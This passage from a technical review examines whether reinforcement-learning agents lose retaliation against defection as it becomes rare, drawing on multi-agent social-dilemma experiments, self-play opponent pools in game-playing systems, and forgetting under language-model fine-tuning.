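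Dividing by the frequency of each colour removes the main problem with counting punishments. If this measure fell as free-riding became rare, that would be evidence that agents were punishing it less reliably. But the estimate also becomes noisier as free-riding becomes rare, which is when it matters most. If the true probability is 30%, the standard error grows from 1 percentage point with 2,000 encounters to 10 with only 20. The rules of the game add to the noise, because agents turn grey less often as one colour takes over. When 90% of the field is one colour, only one berry in ten turns its eater grey.

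#### Probes with learning switched off

The 2022 version of the taboo experiment, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, stages violations to make up for their shortage. Its procedure is very close to a checkpoint test. Köster and colleagues saved a copy of each agent at 20 evenly spaced points in a run of about a billion steps. They put each copy in an empty room with a single marked player, switched learning off, and counted the steps until the copy fired, up to a limit of 30. They repeated this 20 times per copy and averaged the results over the 12 agents in each population. There were 15 populations for each set of taboos.

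A slower response is easier to interpret in the empty room than in the original game. The marked player is always in front of the agent and there are no berries to distract it, so the delay can't come from a shortage of violations or from better opportunities elsewhere.

Agents trained with two taboos punished the marked player more than agents trained with one. The more readily a population punished that player during the first fifth of training, the less it was drawn to the poisonous berry in the second fifth. The correlation was −0.86 with one taboo and −0.46 with two, although the second figure could be due to chance. Köster and colleagues use the probes to support their argument that agents must learn to enforce a rule before others learn to obey it. They do not discuss whether the response to a marked player weakened after violations had become rare.

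A researcher could easily compare each population's final copy with the copy that fired fastest while taboo-breaking was common. Because the fastest of several noisy measurements is partly luck, it would be safer to choose the early copy using half of the repeats and measure it on the other half. Köster and colleagues have published the learning trajectories behind their plots, so it may be possible to look for a late decline without training new agents.

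The probes lack an unmarked player as a control. Agents met only a marked player and several kinds of berry, so an agent that had begun to fire at everyone would score as an excellent punisher. This gap is serious because indiscriminate punishment is the failure that Köster and colleagues found in 2020. Showing each copy an unmarked player as well, and comparing how often it fires at the marked and unmarked players, would separate a loss of accuracy from a loss of willingness to punish.

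### Supply, cost and memory

None of these experiments measures erosion directly. The 2022 probes come closest, since they test saved agents on an identical violation throughout training.

The experiments also differ in ways that should affect how well retaliation lasts.

| Experiment | Violations once agents behave well | Direct reward for punishing a violator | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
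| Anastassacos and colleagues | Accidental defections in 2.5% of cooperators' moves | 1 more than cooperating | Latest episode only |
| Köster and colleagues | Any taboo berries that agents still eat | 15 | Recent 100-step sequences |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | Any remaining free-riding or planting of other colours | 0.2 in the berry game, 1 in the cleaning game, if the classifier agrees | Recent 100-step sequences, plus a frozen classifier |
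| Dasgupta and Musolesi | Deliberate defections, and accidents in at least 0.5% of cooperators' moves | 2, or −3 in the version where agents never punished | Batches of 100 |

Some violations continued in all of these experiments. Even at Dasgupta and Musolesi's lowest exploration rate for playing, a fully cooperative population would produce about one accidental defection every two episodes, because its five agents make about 100 moves per episode. So none of the experiments shows what happens to agents that no longer encounter any defection.

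The rewards also make retaliation easier to keep than it would be in many other settings. In every population that learned to punish, punishing a violator brought an immediate gain. Where the designers made it a net loss, agents didn't learn it. These experiments therefore don't cover retaliation that lowers the punisher's immediate reward and benefits it only by changing how the partner behaves later. An agent in that position has less reason to keep retaliating when defections are rare, and accidental defections may teach it to forgive.

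Memory probably did little to protect retaliation in the first three experiments, because the agents trained only on recent experience. The exception is the frozen classifier, which preserves the group's earlier judgement about what deserves punishment. It has its own weights, so training the rest of the agent can't alter it, much as a separate fear model protected an agent's knowledge of where it might fall. But because it is frozen, it also can't adjust if the group's norm changes.

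Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents likewise use a separate network for punishing, so learning to play the dilemma can't interfere with it. But what this network learns about one situation could still interfere with what it has learned about another. Its input is only the two players' last moves, so there are four possible situations. Punishing loses 10 points after mutual cooperation and earns 2 after a defection, and exploration keeps producing examples of the loss. If the network carried over even a fifth of that loss to its estimate for punishing after a defection, the advantage of retaliating would be gone. Further defections would correct the error, so the experiment would need a long period without any to show whether retaliation survives.

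## Large training runs: game-playing systems and language models

In competitive games, agents often abandon a strategy because their opponents have learned to beat it. The opponents then stop getting practice against that strategy and may forget how to beat it, much as a cooperating agent may forget how to retaliate against defection. Engineers who train game-playing systems have guarded against this for years, and some have measured it.

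### Why game-playing agents practise against their past selves

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that such agents can cycle through strategies and forget how to play against their own earlier versions. The usual remedy is to save copies of the agent during training and reuse some as opponents.

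Two large projects in 2019 trained agents against older versions of themselves. One was OpenAI Five, the first AI system to beat the world champions at an esports game, Dota 2. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it played its latest version in 80% of training games and older versions in the other 20%, to avoid what they call strategy collapse. They also say that experiments on this scale were too expensive to test every design choice separately. The 20% share is therefore evidence that they expected strategy collapse without older opponents, but not of how much forgetting those opponents prevented.

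AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the video game StarCraft II, relied much more heavily on past opponents. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe main agents that played 35% of their games in ordinary self-play and 50% against all past players in the training pool. They played the other 15% against past versions they could no longer beat and past "exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses in the main ones. If there were no such opponents, those games were also self-play.

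Within the pool, an opponent's chance of selection was proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is the agent's win rate against it and p is a positive constant. An opponent that the agent always beat was never selected. This could have allowed forgetting, but separate machines kept re-measuring the win rates, a safeguard that prioritised replay lacks. If the agent forgot how to beat an old opponent, its win rate against that opponent fell and the opponent came back into training.

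Vinyals and colleagues also compared ways of choosing opponents in a smaller version of the experiment, with one map and one type of match. The table gives each agent's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, and its lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over training.

| Opponents during training | Elo rating | Win rate against most difficult past version |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1519 | 46% |
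| All past versions equally | 1143 | 69% |
| Past versions, favouring the hardest | 1273 | 70% |
| Half latest version, half hardest past versions | 1540 | 71% |

Agents that trained only against the latest version of themselves scored almost as high as the best agents on the ordinary rating, but they did much worse against some of their past versions. Their forgetting was partial, since they still won nearly half of their games against the most difficult past version.

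### Forgetting an answer or changing strategy

An agent can lose to an old opponent without having forgotten anything. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that switches from paper to scissors starts beating paper but losing to rock, which it used to beat. A tit-for-tat player, by contrast, can stay ready to retaliate without lowering its score in the game while its partner cooperates. Win rates against past opponents can therefore overstate how easily agents lose a conditional response.

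In *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020), Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues used a version of rock-paper-scissors in which this exchange is not always necessary. A match lasts ten rounds and the agent remembers the last three, so it can recognise a player that favours rock and respond with paper. They saved 100 copies of each agent during training and played every copy against every other.

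Agents that trained only against their latest version cycled between beating and losing to their past and future versions. Those that trained against the more recent half of their history usually beat opponents from that half but lost to those just outside it. Agents that trained against their whole history beat most of their past versions and did not cycle. As the range of opponents in training moved forward, so did the point at which agents started to lose, which is good evidence that practice was maintaining the responses. Each set of results comes from a single training run, although Hernandez and colleagues say the behaviour was typical of many runs.

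In another version, agents kept old opponents in the pool but rarely played them, and these agents cycled too. The chance of choosing an opponent was inversely proportional to the square of its age, so with 100 stored opponents, the older half would get less than 1% of the games.

#### Preventing forgetting without past opponents

In *Policy Consolidation for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2019) trained simulated sumo wrestlers only against the latest versions of themselves, then matched each final agent against its earlier versions. Several agents trained with PPO lost to a significant share of their earlier versions, and others had very uneven results.

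The paper's method links the agent's policy to a chain of seven further networks, each changing more slowly than the one before. A penalty keeps neighbouring policies similar, so both recent and much older behaviour limit how far the current policy can change. With this penalty, the final agents beat almost all earlier versions of themselves and lost narrowly to only a few very late ones. Some ordinary PPO agents also forgot little when a stronger penalty limited each update, but they were weaker wrestlers at every stage of training.

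These results suggest that much of the forgetting was avoidable, because agents could become stronger without losing their learned responses to old opponents. But the method, like the reference-policy penalties described earlier, compares policies only in situations that the current agent visits. Sumo bouts against different opponents share many situations, so the penalty probably preserves a wrestler's old responses better than it would preserve unused retaliation.

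#### Newer results

In Singh's *Territory Paint Wars* (2026), two agents compete to paint squares on a grid. After 8,000 training episodes, an agent won 73.5% of games against a player that moved at random. After 12,000, it won only 21.6%. Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% throughout, because both agents were changing together. A researcher who tracked only that win rate would have missed the decline, just as a steady reward of 3 per round can hide the loss of retaliation.

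Singh then replaced the training partner with the random player in 20% of episodes. Ten agents trained this way beat the random player in 77.1% of games on average, with results ranging from 55.7% to 93.9%. Singh observed the collapse in one run. The agents were tested against the same random player used in training, so the improvement shows the value of continued practice against that opponent rather than a general ability to handle unfamiliar ones. For retaliation, the equivalent would be to keep some defectors in the training population.

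Other recent experiments found no benefit from training against past opponents. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, trained agents on a four-player card game. Against the best scripted opponents, PPO agents won 43.5% of games after training against their current version and 40.6% after training against saved earlier versions. Patwa suggests that training against old opponents wasted practice on mistakes the agent had already learned to exploit. *Syllabus* (2024) reports no difference between the two approaches in laser tag when agents faced a random player.

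We can't learn much about forgetting from either result, because neither test pitted the agents against earlier versions of themselves. Patwa's comparison also rests on one training run per method, and both experiments may have been too short for past opponents to help. In AlphaStar's experiments, similarly, agents that were strong overall did poorly against some old versions.

Designers still reserve some training games for old opponents. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark based on a fighting game, includes a method in which the agent plays 20% of its games against old opponents, favouring those that currently beat it. *ShuttleArena* (2026) describes badminton agents that first trained mostly against recent versions of themselves. Their progress tended to level off after about three million steps, possibly because they had adapted to a narrow style of play, so the next stage used mostly older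 versions as opponents.

### Cooperative agents with changing partners

Agents can also forget how to work with a partner. In *MEAL*, Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to prepare soup with eight partners in turn, spending 100 million steps with each. Some partners handled only onions or only plates, one did nothing, and others had learned their own ways of working. None of them changed during training, so if the agent later did worse with an earlier partner, a change in that partner's behaviour could not be the reason.

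An ordinary agent forgot much of what it had learned each time its partner changed. Agents penalized for changing the weights that mattered for earlier partners kept much more of their skill and scored higher. Weight protection helped more here than in the parking experiments, where it made only a small difference.

Tomilin and colleagues decided when to replace each partner, so they knew when to start protecting the weights. When a population gradually becomes cooperative, there is no such moment, because defections grow rarer over thousands of episodes. A designer would have to decide when the agents had learned retaliation well enough to preserve it. Protecting the weights too early could preserve a poor response, and doing so too late might preserve one that had already begun to erode.

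Larger teams may also forget more. In a separate experiment with changing kitchens, Tomilin and colleagues measured forgetting on a scale from 0 (no loss) to 1 (complete loss). On medium-sized kitchens, forgetting rose from 0.06 with two learning agents to 0.82 with four, even though the agents used weight protection. Tests with two agents can therefore overestimate how well a response survives in a larger population.

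### Opponents who profit from a gap

Malloy, Sims and colleagues (2020) point out in *Consolidation via Policy Information Regularization in Deep RL for Multi-Agent Games* that a competitor can learn to take advantage when an agent has forgotten a response. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a strategy that the agent no longer knows how to answer starts winning as soon as an opponent tries it, so the opponent learns to use it more often. This hurts the agent, but it also gives the agent the experience it needs to relearn its answer.

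A cooperating partner has less reason to look for such a gap, because a failed test is costly. Suppose the partner earns 3 per round, its discount factor is 0.9, and it defects once to see what happens. It cooperates in the next round while it waits for the reply. If the agent retaliates, the partner gains 1 and then loses 3 a round later, for a total of

1 − 0.9 × 3 = −1.7

If the agent does not retaliate, the partner can defect in every round from the third onwards and gain 1 each time. The test is then worth

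1 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.1

The partner should therefore test the agent if it estimates more than about a 16% chance that the agent no longer retaliates. A partner that reasons about the agent's training might well arrive at an estimate that high. An ordinary Q-learner does not estimate this chance. It has only an old estimate of what defecting earns, from when other agents punished defection. If it has stopped exploring, it will not try defecting again until something else, such as interference, changes that estimate.

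Opponents in a competitive game are therefore likely to find and exploit a forgotten response sooner than a cooperating partner would discover lost retaliation. But competitive agents keep changing their strategies, so, like the agents learning to park, they may forget faster than two settled cooperators. Forgetting rates from self-play therefore set neither an upper nor a lower limit on how fast cooperators lose retaliation.

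AlphaStar's designers trained some agents, called main exploiters, only to beat the current main agents, which then had to fix the weaknesses the exploiters found. Retaliation could be tested similarly by training a new partner only to maximise its own payoff against a cooperator whose policy is frozen. If that partner learned to defect and kept doing so, the cooperator's retaliation would be too weak to deter it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did the equivalent for pricing agents by calculating the most profitable strategy against each one.

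### What language models forget under reinforcement learning

A language model learns a great deal from text before anyone trains it for a particular task, and this later training can damage what it knows. That training can be supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce answers the trainers supply, or reinforcement learning, where it produces its own answers and learns from the rewards they earn.

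Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on language models and on models that control robots. At similar performance on a new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had kept significantly more of their earlier abilities. Forgetting depended on how far the model had moved from the original, as measured by the KL divergence between their answers on the new task. Many policies can solve a task, and reinforcement learning tended to find one close to the original model, while supervised fine-tuning could end up arbitrarily far away, depending on the answers it was trained on.

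*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning. This is surprising because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate on one good kind of answer, while supervised fine-tuning trains the model to produce all the kinds in its data, so one would expect reinforcement learning to erase more of what the model could do before. In a simple mathematical model, that can happen if the original policy favours a single kind of answer. If the policy starts with several, as a language model probably does, reinforcement learning can shift one of them towards the new task and leave the others largely intact.

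Reinforcement learning can still cause substantial forgetting, even though it causes less than supervised fine-tuning. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and database queries. After training with standard methods, the models could solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. Some of the 15% loss may be due to chance, because a model can solve a hard problem in one set of attempts and fail in the next. But performance over many attempts also fell, often below that of the original model, which chance would not explain.

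#### Why small changes can still matter

Shenfeld and colleagues' result seems to imply that retaliation should survive if forgetting follows the KL divergence on cooperative rounds. A model that already cooperates 99% of the time can't change much on those rounds, so the divergence will be small.

The small tit-for-tat policy with a shared bias towards cooperation is a counterexample. As its probability of cooperating after cooperation rises from 99% to 99.9%, its probability of retaliating falls from 73% to 46%. The KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is then

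0.999 × ln(0.999 / 0.99) + 0.001 × ln(0.001 / 0.01) ≈ 0.007

after cooperation, but about 0.16 after defection, or more than 20 times as much. A tiny change in the situations a researcher measures can therefore accompany a large change in one that the researcher doesn't. A language model has far more parameters than this policy and may keep the two situations apart. Still, a finding about average forgetting across many abilities doesn't guarantee the survival of a particular response, especially one so closely related to the behaviour in training.

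### What a penalty for leaving the original model protects

Designers often penalise an agent for moving away from the original model, the one it started from before reinforcement learning. This penalty can preserve retaliation directly only if the original model retaliated. If the agent learned to retaliate during reinforcement learning, the penalty pulls it back towards a model that did not. AlphaStar's designers penalised their agents for departing from a policy trained on human games, yet agents that played only against their latest versions still became worse against some past ones. Human games could not show the agents how to counter strategies that they invented later.

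A designer could instead use a copy of the agent saved when it was retaliating well. For a language model, the designer would also need training prompts that describe a defection, because the penalty compares the two models only on training prompts.

Once such prompts are present, the form of the penalty matters. The standard penalty, reverse KL, averages over the current model's answers, while forward KL averages over the original model's answers. Suppose the original model retaliates after half of all defections and the current model retaliates less and less often.

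| Trained model's probability of retaliating | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0% | 0.69 | Infinite |

The reverse KL penalty is only slightly larger when a model gives up retaliation completely than when it almost gives it up, so a large enough reward for forgiving would outweigh the penalty. The forward KL penalty grows without limit as the probability of retaliation approaches zero, so the model has to keep some chance of retaliating.

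Li and colleagues' method uses this property. Before training, they collect answers from the original model and identify the problems it almost always solves. During training, a forward-KL penalty, or a related one that treats the two models more evenly, keeps the new model close to those stored answers. The penalty doesn't apply to problems that were difficult for the original model, so the new model is free to change on those. They found that this largely prevented forgetting on tasks outside the training set and improved results on the training tasks.

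They describe the stored answers as a form of rehearsal. The answers play much the same role as old defections in a replay buffer. A trainer could store retaliatory answers this way too, with the same risk of preserving a response that no longer suits the model's partners.

### Testing language-model agents in games

*MARSHAL* (2025) trains language models by self-play in strategic games and compares them with models trained against a fixed expert. When the training game was noughts and crosses, the model trained against the expert did better at that game, scoring 88.0 to the self-play model's 75.3 when moving first. It scored lower on Simple Hanabi, a cooperative card game that neither model had trained on, with 12.2 to the self-play model's 29.8, but higher in one poker game when moving second. Training against a narrow set of opponents can therefore produce narrow skills in language models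 as well.

The comparison measures how well skills transfer to new games. It doesn't test whether retaliation survives at successive checkpoints, and the games are not repeated social dilemmas. Researchers have found that language models can sometimes keep a conditional behaviour through further training that never triggers it. Whether a model keeps retaliation probably depends on how it learned to retaliate and on how closely the new training resembles the situations that call for retaliation.

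A checkpoint test is easier to set up for a language model than for most other agents, because the researcher can write a game history into the prompt, with or without a defection, and sample the next move many times. Varying the number of rounds and the description of the game would help distinguish a general response from a memorised answer to a familiar example.

The original model needs the same test, because its pretraining text probably described tit-for-tat and it may retaliate before it has played any training games. If it does, later retaliation would not show that the model had learned it from its partners, and a drop in retaliation during training could be the loss of behavior learned from text. The test should record moves rather than explanations, because a model might describe tit-for-tat correctly and still cooperate after its partner defects.
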